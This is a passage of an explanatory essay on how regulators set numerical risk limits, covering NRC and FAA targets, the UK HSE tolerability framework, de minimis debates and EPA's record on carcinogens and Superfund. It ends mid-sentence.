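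The NRC based its limits on how often people die from other causes. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death for the average person living within a mile of a plant. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. (A trial version in 1983 used 50 miles.) At the time, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals limited the added annual risk to about 1 in 2 million for accidental death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer death.

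The NRC chose 0.1 percent because it wanted any added risk to be insignificant, but 1 percent or 0.01 percent would also have fit that description. Taken literally, the goals also depend on dangers unrelated to reactors, so they would loosen if more people died of drug overdoses and tighten if cars became safer. The goals guide the NRC's rules and do not define "adequate protection", so a plant that misses a goal is not automatically breaking the law.

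For rocket launches, the FAA limits the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public. It adopted a figure from the US Air Force, which aimed to make rockets launched from its ranges no more dangerous to people below than ordinary aircraft overhead. The FAA allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches from falling debris, 30 from toxic gases and 30 from explosions. In 2016 it merged these into a single limit of 100 per million, or 1 in 10,000. The old limits added up to 90 per million, and the FAA rounded up because it did not think the estimates were accurate to more than one significant figure.

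Although the merged limit changes the total permitted risk only slightly, a rocket whose only real danger is debris can now pose more than three times the debris risk that the old rule permitted. Because the limit applies to each launch, the public's overall risk grows with the number of launches. If there were 100 launches a year, all exactly at the limit, the public could expect about one casualty a century.

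### The British framework

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety and formerly regulated nuclear safety, published its limits after a public inquiry into a new nuclear power station. In 1986 the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the HSE explain what risks it considered tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could respond. The HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), which distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get some benefit and expect others to control it and reduce it where they can. They accept a risk when they are willing to take it more or less as it is.

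HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, extends the approach to other hazards and divides risks into three regions:

- Above a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- Below 1 in a million a year, for either group, it is "broadly acceptable".
- In between it is tolerable if it is ALARP, or as low as reasonably practicable.

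British nuclear regulators still used both figures for the public in 2020, according to Koessler and colleagues.

The ceiling for workers roughly matched the risk that high-risk groups already ran in industries such as mining. The HSE set the ceiling for the public ten times lower because other people impose the risk on them. It chose the floor, an added risk of 1 in a million a year, by comparison with the total risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. The floor is 10,000 times smaller, and people commonly run risks at least that large by using gas or electricity at home.

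The HSE acknowledges that these ceilings seldom make a difference, because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 for workers in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. All three risks were less than a tenth of the workers' ceiling. Employers cannot meet the limits by replacing staff frequently to shorten each person's exposure, because the HSE calculates the risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure.

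The ALARP duty therefore determines most of the precautions an employer must take. It goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The court required an employer to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer could refuse a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test resembles cost-benefit balancing but is deliberately weighted towards safety, so an employer may have to pay for a precaution that costs several times what its benefits are worth.

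At the imaginary plant described earlier, each of the 100 neighbouring villagers faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, exactly the British ceiling, and the safety system costs about eleven times what its benefits are worth. If the risk were any higher, the owner would have to install the system or reduce the risk another way, and would otherwise normally have to close the plant. At the ceiling or just below it, the owner could ask whether a ratio of eleven to one is grossly disproportionate. British law does not set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but analysts rarely use one above ten for risks to the public, so the owner might narrowly avoid having to install the system.

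Most cases don't require this calculation. The HSE expects companies to start with recognised good practice, whatever their risk estimates show, and finds that this usually controls the risk. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard has to be there even when workers use the machine only briefly. Numbers matter more for new or unusual hazards, where good practice may not exist yet.

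The HSE describes both boundaries as guidelines. It may allow a risk above the ceiling for exceptional reasons, such as when emergency crews are saving lives. Below the floor, it does not usually ask for further precautions, but the legal duty to take reasonably practicable ones continues, so the "broadly acceptable" level is not a full negligible-risk floor. In the late 1990s, for example, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the floor. The HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at much greater risk than the average.

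### Limits on large accidents

The HSE has a separate limit for accidents that could kill many people at once. It considers a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident there killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to several large industrial installations. Experts estimated the risk, Parliament discussed their reports, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous goods. The HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

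A single point like this does not cover accidents of other sizes. Regulators who want a complete limit use an FN-curve, a graph that shows the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Engineers draw the curve for a site from their estimates of what could go wrong, and the regulator draws a limit line on the same graph. The site fails if its curve rises above the line at any point. Most limit lines have the form

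*F*(*N*) = *C* / *N*^*a*,

where *C* sets the overall strictness and *a* determines how quickly the limit tightens as the death toll rises. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times less likely.

The Dutch government chose the second kind of line for hazardous installations, with *C* equal to 0.001 for accidents that kill ten or more people. It reasoned that one accident with 100 deaths disrupts society more than ten accidents with ten deaths each. The HSE gives only the figure for 50 deaths and cites other work on how to extend it. The table shows the HSE figure extended with *a* equal to 1, a common choice, alongside the Dutch line.

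| Deaths, at least | British limit per year, extended from 50 deaths | Dutch limit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The imaginary plant's risk is exactly on the extended British line for 100 deaths. It is 1,000 times the Dutch limit, and would still be 100 times that limit after the $1 million safety system was installed.

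The exponent also determines how many expected deaths a line permits at each accident size. If a site could have only one kind of accident, the extended British line would permit 0.01 expected deaths a year for an accident of any size. The Dutch line would permit 0.0001 a year if the accident killed ten people and 0.000001 if it killed 1,000, so each death in the larger accident has 100 times the weight of a death in the smaller one. The standard cost-benefit calculation gives all deaths equal weight. The American launch limit also weights casualties equally, because it applies to the total expected number, whether they would occur in one accident or many.

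Regulators' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. The extended British line is looser than any of these. The limits also differ in legal force. The Netherlands later turned its line into a guide value, which local authorities could exceed if they explained why.

Any such limit also depends on what counts as one site. If a company could divide a chemical works into ten parts and have each assessed separately, the works could pose ten times the permitted risk. The HSE prevents this by assessing all the chemical plant that one company controls at one location as a single site. It does not set a limit for all sites in the country combined, so national risk can rise as companies build more sites.

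### Everyday risks, borrowed limits and cost-benefit analysis

Regulators have justified these numbers by comparison with risks people already run, by borrowing from other regulators and by weighing costs against benefits.

Regulators can compare a hazard with everyday risks to show that it would hardly change a person's chances of dying. This works well for small risks to individuals, but the result depends on which everyday risk they choose. A yearly risk of 1 in a million is ten times the risk of death by lightning and about a hundredth of the risk from traffic in Britain around 1990. The Dutch government used the death rate of children aged about 10 to 14, which was the lowest of any age group at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year. It let a hazardous installation add 1 percent of that. This gave a limit of 1 in a million a year, close to the NRC's goals even though the NRC used a different comparison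 and percentage.

Small additions also accumulate. A thousand hazards that each added 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death would together double it. People may not accept a familiar risk when somebody else imposes it. The HSE notes that they demand much lower levels for imposed risks, and that the same 1 in 1,000 chance of death can matter more to them from one hazard than from another. A chemical plant's neighbours, unlike drivers, may get nothing in return for the danger. Regulators have few everyday comparisons for accidents that kill thousands, though they can look at natural disasters.

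Borrowing a limit makes regulation more consistent, which is valuable when two industries expose people to similar dangers. But the borrower inherits any weakness in the reasoning behind it. The British nuclear figures show how a limit can spread. By 1992 the HSE reported that regulators of other major industrial risks were increasingly adopting its approach, although it did not intend the same limits to apply everywhere. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the HSE's 2001 document as widely used in industry. Judging by the paper's title, they are critical of the results.

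A borrowed number can also change its meaning when the unit changes. EPA's ceiling for the most exposed person and the British ceiling for the public are both 1 in 10,000, but the British figure is per year, while EPA's covers a 70-year lifetime and counts cancers instead of deaths. EPA's ceiling works out to about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is some 70 times stricter than the British ceiling and close to the British floor. Aviation's one in a billion is a far smaller number than either ceiling, but it applies to each type of failure in each hour of flight. If all 100 assumed failures occur at exactly that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year has about a 1 in 12,500 chance each year of being aboard when one happens.

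Unlike the other two, cost-benefit analysis can show whether a tighter limit would be worth its cost. Similar reasoning appears in several of the cases above. The FDA raised its permitted cancer risk so that farmers and food companies could keep useful products. The HSE normally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if the yearly risk to a resident would exceed 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than its general ceiling for the public. One reason is that refusing permission for new houses is cheap compared with making an existing site safer.

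The result holds only for the costs and dangers used to calculate it. In the imaginary plant, the safety system was worth buying if an accident would kill about 1,100 people or more, but not if it would kill 100. A regulator who sets one limit for two such plants, one with each death toll, will demand too much of one or too little of the other, at least by the standards of the analysis. Cost-benefit analysis also places no upper bound on the risk that people may have to bear if the benefits are large enough, as the HSE points out.

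Ministers arrived at the Canvey Island figure of 1 in 5,000 by looking at the estimated risk from a particular group of installations beside the Thames, after improvements, and deciding that the country could tolerate it. They did not derive it from a table of everyday dangers or from the monetary value of a life, so it does not fit neatly under any of these justifications. Their decision gives the figure a democratic authority that most of the others lack, but the HSE has since applied it to sites that Parliament never discussed.

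## What are the arguments for and against excluding costs?

A law that excludes costs can require a company to spend $1 million on safety measures worth $90,000, and the company will want to know why. Defenders cite the rights of the people at risk and how companies and officials behave when costs are open to argument. Critics answer that no level of risk above zero is special, and that a rule ignoring costs can itself cause harm.

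### The case for excluding costs

The moral argument for excluding costs is based on consent. A chemical plant's neighbours never agreed to the danger, and much of the gain goes to other people. Yet cost-benefit balancing could justify almost any risk to them if the profit were large enough. If it is wrong to put people in serious danger for others' gain without their consent, the law needs a limit on risk that applies however large the gain. European law tends towards this view. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duty to regulate AI, cites a ruling by the EU's General Court that authorities must give health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests.

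Precedence need not mean that costs never count. Adler discusses a view held by the philosopher David McCarthy, in which imposing any risk of death infringes a person's rights, but a benefit can justify it by exceeding the expected harm by some multiple. Suppose a dirty factory process is expected to cause 10 more deaths a year than a clean one and saves $70 million. At $6 million per life, the expected harm is $60 million, so the process passes a cost-benefit test but fails McCarthy's, because a benefit only 1.17 times the harm is too small. If the risk fell a hundredfold and the savings stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about 117 and the process might be acceptable. If the savings also fell a hundredfold, the ratio would return to 1.17, and the process would be wrong again despite the tiny risk. Rights of this kind call for weighting lives heavily, much as the British test of gross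 disproportion does, rather than for a fixed limit. Defenders of a ceiling can still object that, with any finite multiple, a large enough profit could justify any risk.

The second argument is that officials may adjust the many figures in a cost-benefit analysis, either because the companies they regulate lobby them or to serve their own idea of the public good. A limit fixed in advance leaves less to adjust and makes cheating easier to see, so legislators who distrust their officials should prefer it. Adler doubts this, and knows of no good evidence that risk assessment is harder to manipulate than cost-benefit analysis. Anyone can check whether a president is at least 35, the minimum age under the US Constitution, but checking a one in a million cancer risk takes a mathematical model that experts will dispute.

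This reply is only partly convincing, because a cost-benefit analysis includes a risk assessment and adds disputable prices to it. But a limit has its own weakness, because a small adjustment to the estimated risk can reverse the decision when the estimate is close to the limit.

A limit has its own weakness, because a small change in the estimated risk can reverse the decision when the estimate is close to the limit.

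Companies also know more than regulators about what a precaution will cost, and they gain from a high estimate if it can excuse them from taking it. A regulator who weighs costs must therefore rely on figures from the party with the most reason to inflate them. Excluding costs removes that incentive. But the same company often knows most about the danger too, and a fixed limit gives it a reason to understate the risk instead. A regulator can check an inflated cost against suppliers' quotations, but may have no similar way to check a company's account of how its own plant could fail.

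The last argument for excluding costs is that it pushes companies to invent cheaper ways to comply. A company that can escape a rule by proving that compliance costs too much has little reason to make compliance cheaper. If the limit holds regardless of cost, the company has to find a cheaper way to comply to stay profitable. Justice Breyer found this purpose in the clean air law of 1970. The approach depends on somebody being able to find the invention. If nobody can, legislators have to close the industry or back down, and companies that expect them to back down may wait instead of investing. A limit also gives a company no reason to reduce pollution further once it complies, whereas a charge on every unit of pollution does.

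### The case against

If every dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, a regulator who may consider only health has no reason to set the limit above zero. Few people want the shutdowns that a limit of zero would cause, so critics conclude that the regulator must consider costs to choose a limit.

The physicist Weinberg, in *Science and Its Limits*, looks for a threshold in nature. He argues that humans have always lived with background radiation and the species has survived, so a small addition should be acceptable. One suggestion is to allow an addition equal to the natural variation in the background, about 20 millirem a year, or a fifth of the average background level. Weinberg concedes that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but thinks that without one the arguments would never end and only lawyers would benefit.

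Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, give several reasons to reject this benchmark, some from earlier critics. Natural hazards such as radon can be dangerous, and some man-made hazards have no natural counterpart. They also reject ignoring whatever scientists cannot detect. If a substance added half a percentage point to the risk of death, investigators could identify the victims if the risk was previously near zero, but could not tell the effect from chance if it was already 10 percent. The added danger is the same in both cases. Weinberg's practical point withstands these objections better than his appeal to nature, because a convention can be worth having even if a slightly different one would have done as well.

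Another objection is that individual limits ignore how many people face the risk. A one in a million chance of death means 0.00001 expected deaths among 10 people and 300 among 300 million. At $10 million per life, preventing the first risk is worth $100 and preventing the second is worth $3 billion, yet the same individual limit applies to both. Defenders can reply that this is intended, because a person's claim to protection should not be weaker when few others share the risk. That is a good reason to protect the 10 people, but it doesn't justify neglecting the 300 million, whom regulators can also protect by adding a limit on societal risk or on total expected deaths.

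Precautions can also hurt people. A ban may deprive patients of a drug or push buyers towards a more dangerous substitute, and a rule that ignores such losses could cause more deaths than it prevents. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by ignoring money but still counting effects on health. Koessler and colleagues separate the choice of how to weigh harms against benefits from the choice of how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and European law on medical devices counts benefits to patients but makes no exception for expense. But money and health can't be fully separated, because people who lose their incomes may lose their health as well.

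Small risks also add up, so a person can be in considerable danger even if every hazard she faces is below the floor. A regulator can divide a total allowable risk among the sources, as aviation authorities do, but this is much harder with chemicals because nobody knows how many sources there will be.

Finally, officials may weigh costs covertly, as the challengers in the clean air case suspected. Critics would rather they did so in public, where others can examine the trade-off. Excluding costs does at least force officials to find a health reason that will stand up in court, and some limits they might prefer because of cost will not have one. But where the science supports a wide range of limits, officials can usually find a defensible health reason for any limit in that range.

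### Adler's challenge to cut-offs

Adler asks whether a regulator should use probability cut-offs at all. He defines a rule as containing a cut-off if the decision depends on whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold. This definition covers ceilings, floors and engineering rules. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers designed many levees to hold back a flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, and disregarded larger floods.

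He begins with an ideal regulator, who lacks full information but reasons perfectly and always tries to do right. Suppose she wants to maximise people's expected welfare. Let *p* be the probability that a policy leads to some disaster, *W*₁ the expected welfare if the disaster happens, and *W*₀ the expected welfare if it does not. The policy's value is

*p* × *W*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *W*₀.

As *p* falls, the disaster counts for less, but it never stops counting. Treating *p* as zero below one in a million might usually give nearly the same answer, but a regulator who can calculate the exact answer without effort has no reason to approximate it. The same conclusion holds if she cares only about health or gives priority to the worst off, because she puts different values into the same formula.

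Theories of rights look more promising, since a person might have a claim only against risks above a certain size. Adler's counterexample is someone who, for thrills, plays Russian roulette with another person using a bomb that has a one in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, he has surely wronged his victim. A theorist could keep the cut-off for unintended risks because ordinary activities such as driving have benefits, but then the benefits, rather than the low probability, excuse the act. Adler also imagines two forms of a pollutant that kills only people with a very rare mutation. One form greatly improves their health while they live, and the other does them no good. A cut-off would excuse a polluter who released either form.

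Three more defences fail, in his view:

- Nobody may be able to prove that a tiny risk caused a particular death. Courts need that proof after a death, but regulators act beforehand.
- Banning every act that might kill someone would bring life to a halt. A ban on acts with a one in a million chance of killing might do so too, since Adler puts the risk from his own driving at least that high.
- People impose small risks on one another, which might seem to even things out. What compensates a person for a risk, however, is her own gain from the activity.

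Social contract theories, at least in their simpler forms, give no cut-off either. If each party to an imaginary contract maximises their own expected welfare, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed, the parties use the formula above. If they follow the philosopher John Rawls and choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, they must consider every possible outcome, however improbable. Adler does not settle what the parties would choose if they were altruistic or were choosing general rules.

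Real regulators cannot list every possible future, so a cut-off may save enough effort to justify the mistakes it causes. Adler finds it plausible that some cut-offs do, but he sees no method for telling which. Saving effort is not enough to justify a cut-off, since tossing a coin or ignoring every cancer risk below 1 in 10 would save even more. To find out whether a cut-off is worth using, a regulator would have to compare it with the full analysis, which is the work it was meant to avoid. The standard theory of when to gather more information does not help, because she would have to repeat the analysis for each possible finding.

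The other practical defence is that legislators should give unreliable officials a cruder rule than morality would, because courts can enforce it more easily. This defence reopens the dispute about lobbying and lacks evidence that cut-offs are easier to police. Adler has therefore shown that defenders of existing limits need evidence about how regulators reason and behave, and that they had offered little by 2007, but he has not shown that any existing limit is a mistake.

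### Ignoring very small probabilities

Counting every possibility has awkward results too. The philosopher Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* describes a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless he gets someone's wallet. If there is a one in a billion chance that the threat is real, and the war would kill several billion people, then refusing adds several expected deaths. Adler's formula seems to require handing over the wallet.

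Smith's other example starts from the common belief that saving a life matters more than curing any number of headaches. If that priority is absolute and every possibility counts, nobody may drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, because the drive might kill someone. Similarly, a law that excludes costs by giving safety absolute priority over money must forbid everything that carries a risk, unless it disregards some small risks.

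Dropping outcomes below some probability from the calculation, which is the obvious fix, can make the answer depend on how the analyst describes the outcomes. In Smith's example, 1 in 10,000 houses has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. Each kind is therefore present in 1 in 20,000 houses. With a cut-off of 1 in 15,000, a person about to drill may ignore the risk of each kind considered separately, but not the risk of asbestos overall.

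Tail discounting is a good technical answer to this. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* describes the method, in which the analyst ranks outcomes from best to worst and ignores the extremes only if their combined probability is below the cut-off. The two kinds of asbestos are equally harmful, so they stay in the calculation together. An FN-curve has a similar advantage because its frequencies are cumulative, so dividing a danger into smaller categories does not remove it from the curve.

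Smith prefers to replace probability with abnormality. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation, as when a bus takes far longer than usual because it broke down. A fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy would need a special explanation, but the drawing of a particular lottery ticket would not. Smith therefore thinks nobody may enter an innocent person in a lottery where the losing ticket means death, however many tickets there are.

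Ignoring abnormal possibilities makes more sense in ordinary life than in safety regulation. In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), Lundgren and Stefánsson object that accidents and pandemics are abnormal almost by definition, and that the worst cases are often the most abnormal. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Average radon readings don't justify a builder in ignoring the chance of a high one, though a thorough test of the materials might. He also accepts that people may ignore some extreme possibilities, such as starting a nuclear war by colliding with a diplomat's car on the way to the shops. That seems right for a shopper, but a nuclear regulator's job is to think about accidents that would need a special explanation.

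Lundgren and Stefánsson have a simpler objection to any rule that ignores small risks completely. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. The rule implies that the paints are equally good, which is plainly false. Smith proposes letting the ignored risk break ties. That solves the example as stated, but if the safer paint cost a penny more, the paints would no longer be tied and a buyer could still ignore the cancer risk.

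Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument is a dilemma about scale. If five million people, living in towns of 10,000, each face a one in a million risk of death, the expected number of deaths in each town is 0.01, which might seem negligible. But the chance of at least one death in the country is over 99 percent, so a regulator who applies the cut-off town by town ignores an almost certain death. To avoid this, they argue, she must consider the whole population over time, including the effects of chemicals not yet invented. No one can do that, so the cut-off no longer saves effort, and the practical defence that Adler left open fails too.

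In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) re-examine the principle using accounts of risk that cover uncertainty as well as probability. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) quote Aven and Seif's defence of the principle as "meaningful and useful" in practice, and reply by clarifying the dilemma. The dilemma still looks too stark, because a regulator who applies a cut-off to the national population and revises it as new hazards appear will make some mistakes, but far fewer than one who applies it town by town.

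Critics of cut-offs also face strange results from their own theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten years, then a slightly lower probability of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks worth taking, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything. They prove that every theory must do one of three things: accept such gambles, sometimes refuse an enormous gain because of a tiny drop in its probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Maximising expected value with no upper bound on value leads to the first. A cut-off leads to the second, because no gain, however large, can make up for a probability that falls just below it.

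The most useful defence of ignoring small probabilities applies only to those with little evidence behind them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses an example from the philosopher Richard Chappell in which an asteroid will destroy the Earth and a billion people could each launch a missile with an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting it. Together they have about a 63 percent chance of success, but if each ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody launches and the Earth is destroyed. The chances in that example are known, whereas nothing in the evidence about the stranger's threat distinguishes one in a billion from one in a trillion. A person may reasonably decline to act on a number she has more or less made up.

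Regulators' estimates fall between these cases. A cancer risk of one in a million is partly a guess, because scientists extrapolate it from much higher doses. But weak evidence cannot show that a risk is below the floor either, and some philosophers think that poor evidence calls for more caution. A floor is safest when regulators have good reason to believe that the true risk is small. Much of this debate may be irrelevant to AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities of disaster people claim are very far from tiny.

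### How far a two-tier standard meets both sides

A two-tier standard sets a maximum level of risk regardless of cost, but no lower level at which risk automatically counts as acceptable. No company may exceed the maximum, however large the profit, which satisfies the argument from consent. Companies also gain nothing by overstating the cost of meeting it. Below the maximum, the regulator weighs the costs of further reductions, which gives it a reason to stop before requiring zero risk.

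Dropping the floor also avoids several objections. Unless the law also demands a substantial improvement, the regulator can require cheap precautions such as the earlier $500 measure, and she would choose the safer playground paint. Population size also counts, because expected deaths grow with the number of people exposed, and small risks from many sources are each included in the calculation instead of ignored.

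Adler's objection to the boundary still applies, because a plant just above the ceiling must buy the $1 million system and one just below it may not have to, though their neighbours are in almost the same danger. A legislature could make the change more gradual by using McCarthy's multiple and letting it rise with the risk. A company near the ceiling would then have to pay for precautions costing many times their benefit, while a very safe one would have to pay only for those worth at least what they cost. This would give officials more to argue about and lobbyists more opportunities to influence the outcome.

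Ignoring costs in the lower tier can also do harm, as in Judge Williams's imagined energy shortage. Legislators can provide for such cases with a narrow exception that has its own limit on risk, as Congress did for pesticide residues. But regulators would then be weighing costs and benefits where the risk is highest and the people exposed to it have the strongest complaint.

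## What happened when regulators excluded costs?

Both sides of the argument predict how officials behave, and researchers can check some of these predictions against the American record on regulating carcinogens. Some of the laws excluded costs while others required agencies to weigh them against benefits, and agencies often published estimates of risk and expense before deciding.

### How agencies treated carcinogens

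In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) collected 132 federal decisions on carcinogens whose risk an agency had estimated beforehand. They used the official estimates without adjustment because those were the numbers officials had when they decided, even though agencies generally use assumptions that overstate the danger.

When few people were exposed, agencies always acted if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk was above about 4 in 1,000, and almost never acted if it was below 1 in 10,000. When the whole country was exposed, the two levels fell to about 3 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Between these levels, agencies seem to have decided based on cost. The paper has cost estimates for only 23 chemicals, but in this range agencies acted if a regulation would cost less than $2 million per life saved, and otherwise did not.

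In practice, agencies had something like a ceiling and a floor on risk and balanced costs against benefits in between, much as the British do, even where the statute required otherwise. In 11 decisions between 1980 and 1985 on carcinogens that reach food indirectly, the FDA set standards but never required anyone to reduce the existing risk, despite the Delaney Clause. Travis and colleagues drew their boundaries around decisions that agencies had already made, which is partly why the decisions fit the pattern. Most of those decisions also come from the Reagan administration.

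Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, statistically analyzed EPA's decisions on 245 uses of pesticides on food crops, 39 uses of asbestos and 40 sources of toxic air pollution. The pesticide and asbestos laws required balancing costs against benefits at the time, while the air law excluded costs. For each group, they estimated the price per cancer case avoided that best explained EPA's decisions. If an agency bans every product that it can ban for less than $50 million per case avoided, and allows the rest, its implied price is $50 million. EPA's decisions had no exact cutoff. It banned asbestos in automatic transmission parts at $500 million per case but allowed asbestos packing, which it could have banned at $43 million per case, so the implied price is a best fit.

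| EPA decisions | Role of costs in the law | Implied price per cancer case avoided (1989 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos products | EPA must weigh them | $49 million |
| Pesticides, risk to workers who apply them | EPA must weigh them | $52 million |
| Toxic air pollutants, before the 1987 vinyl chloride ruling | Excluded | $15 million |
| The same, after the ruling, where the highest individual risk was below 1 in 10,000 | EPA may weigh them | $15 million |
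| The same, after the ruling, where that risk was above 1 in 10,000 | Excluded | No sign that cost mattered |

Before 1987, EPA weighed costs under a law that prohibited it from doing so, and was willing to spend less per cancer case prevented under that law than under the two that required balancing. The court's ruling then changed EPA's behaviour, but only for the larger risks. For example, plants that make elemental phosphorus release radioactive material into the air. In 1984 EPA could have cut the most exposed neighbour's lifetime risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 for $2.9 million a year, but it declined because so few people were at risk. In 1989 it required a reduction to the same level for $2.4 million a year. EPA estimated that this would prevent about one cancer every 20 years, at roughly $50 million each. That same year it required no such reduction from coal-fired power stations,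 where the highest individual risk was 1 in 40,000 and controls would have cost $22 billion per case prevented.

Van Houtven and Cropper conclude that a ban on considering costs is hard to enforce without going to court. Their evidence for the period after the ruling covers only about three years, and the implied prices are imprecise. They are also unsure whether EPA had a ceiling for pesticides. A model that included a ceiling fitted the decisions better than pure balancing, but the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance, with a test statistic of 7.80 against a threshold of 7.82. A balancing law did not produce a consistent price either. For consumers who ate pesticide residues, the implied price was below $100,000 per case, perhaps because officials did not believe their own estimates, which assumed that food carried the maximum legal residue.

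### Cleaning up waste sites

Under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, EPA generally requires a cleanup if one person's lifetime cancer risk from a site would be 1 in 10,000 or more. It may consider cost only when choosing among remedies that protect health and comply with other environmental standards. The person at risk may be hypothetical, because EPA's analysts assumed that houses would be built on any site where they could be. The analysts did not count how many people the contamination was likely to reach.

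Stephen Breyer described one result of excluding costs in a book he published shortly before he joined the Supreme Court. The last stage of cleaning up a dump in New Hampshire, burning the soil, would cost $9.3 million. The site was a swamp where no children played. Even if they had, they could already have eaten small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm, and burning it would raise this to 245 days.

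Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, quote this case and then ask how typical it was. For 150 sites where EPA had chosen a remedy in 1991 or 1992, they combined the agency's contamination measurements with data on the people living nearby. They estimated that without a cleanup the sites would cause 731 cancers over 30 years, 652 of them at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. At the median site, the cleanup would prevent 0.017 cancers, or about one every 1,800 years. The median cost per cancer prevented was $384 million.

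The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* gives the average for the same study as only $3 million per case. Both figures are correct. The cleanups cost $2.2 billion and prevented 731 cancers, an average of $3 million each, but nearly all the benefit came from a few places. EPA could have prevented 704 of the cancers for $72 million by carrying out only the large projects that cost less than $5 million per case.

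Counting only cancers makes the programme look worse than it was. *The Superfund Debate*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that the main danger at old mines is often lead, which damages the nervous system, and that mines are among the most expensive sites to clean. By Viscusi and Hamilton's figures, some 113,000 people lived within a mile of a site that exposed them to at least one chemical above the level considered free of non-cancer health risks. A policy of cleaning up only where it cost less than $5 million per cancer prevented would have left 42,500 of them exposed.

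EPA spent Superfund money badly largely because it ignored how many people were in danger, which is a separate choice from ignoring costs. A regulator who excluded costs but ranked sites by expected cancer cases would have started with Sunnyvale too.

### Air standards that were too weak

Regulators who exclude costs can still set weaker limits than cost-benefit analysis would support. *Rethinking Health-Based Environmental Standards* (Livermore and Revesz, 2014) found that this is usually true of the national air quality standards. EPA may not use costs to set these limits, but it publishes a cost-benefit analysis alongside them, so Livermore and Revesz could compare the limit EPA chose with the alternatives it rejected. In their updated figures, a stricter limit would have produced larger net benefits for all five pollutants with usable data: lead, ozone, fine particles, sulphur dioxide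 and nitrogen oxides. An earlier ozone limit, from 2008, was an exception.

In 2015, EPA set its ozone limit at 70 parts per billion rather than 65. Outside California, the 70 limit would cost $1.4 billion and bring benefits of $2.9 billion to $5.9 billion. The 65 limit would cost $16 billion and bring benefits of $15 billion to $30 billion. At the midpoint of each benefit range, the net benefit is $3 billion for the 70 limit and $6.5 billion for the 65 limit. At the low end, the 70 limit has a net benefit of $1.5 billion, but the 65 limit costs $1 billion more than it brings in benefits.

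The result for lead is less robust because much of the benefit comes from gains in children's IQ, whose value depends heavily on how much analysts discount the future. The table gives the midpoint estimates of net benefits for the 2008 decision.

| Limit on lead in air (micrograms per cubic metre) | Net benefit, discounted at 3% a year | Net benefit, discounted at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $2,660 million | $539 million |
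| 0.15 (EPA's choice) | $3,825 million | −$60 million |
| 0.10 | $4,855 million | −$205 million |

The strictest limit is best at a 3 percent discount rate, and the loosest is best at 7 percent. Livermore and Revesz reach their conclusion by averaging the results at the two rates.

A rule that ignores costs can end up weaker than balancing for a few reasons. Officials have to stop somewhere above zero, and they know that a very strict limit will be expensive even if they cannot say so. EPA's first lead standard, in 1978, shows how this can happen:

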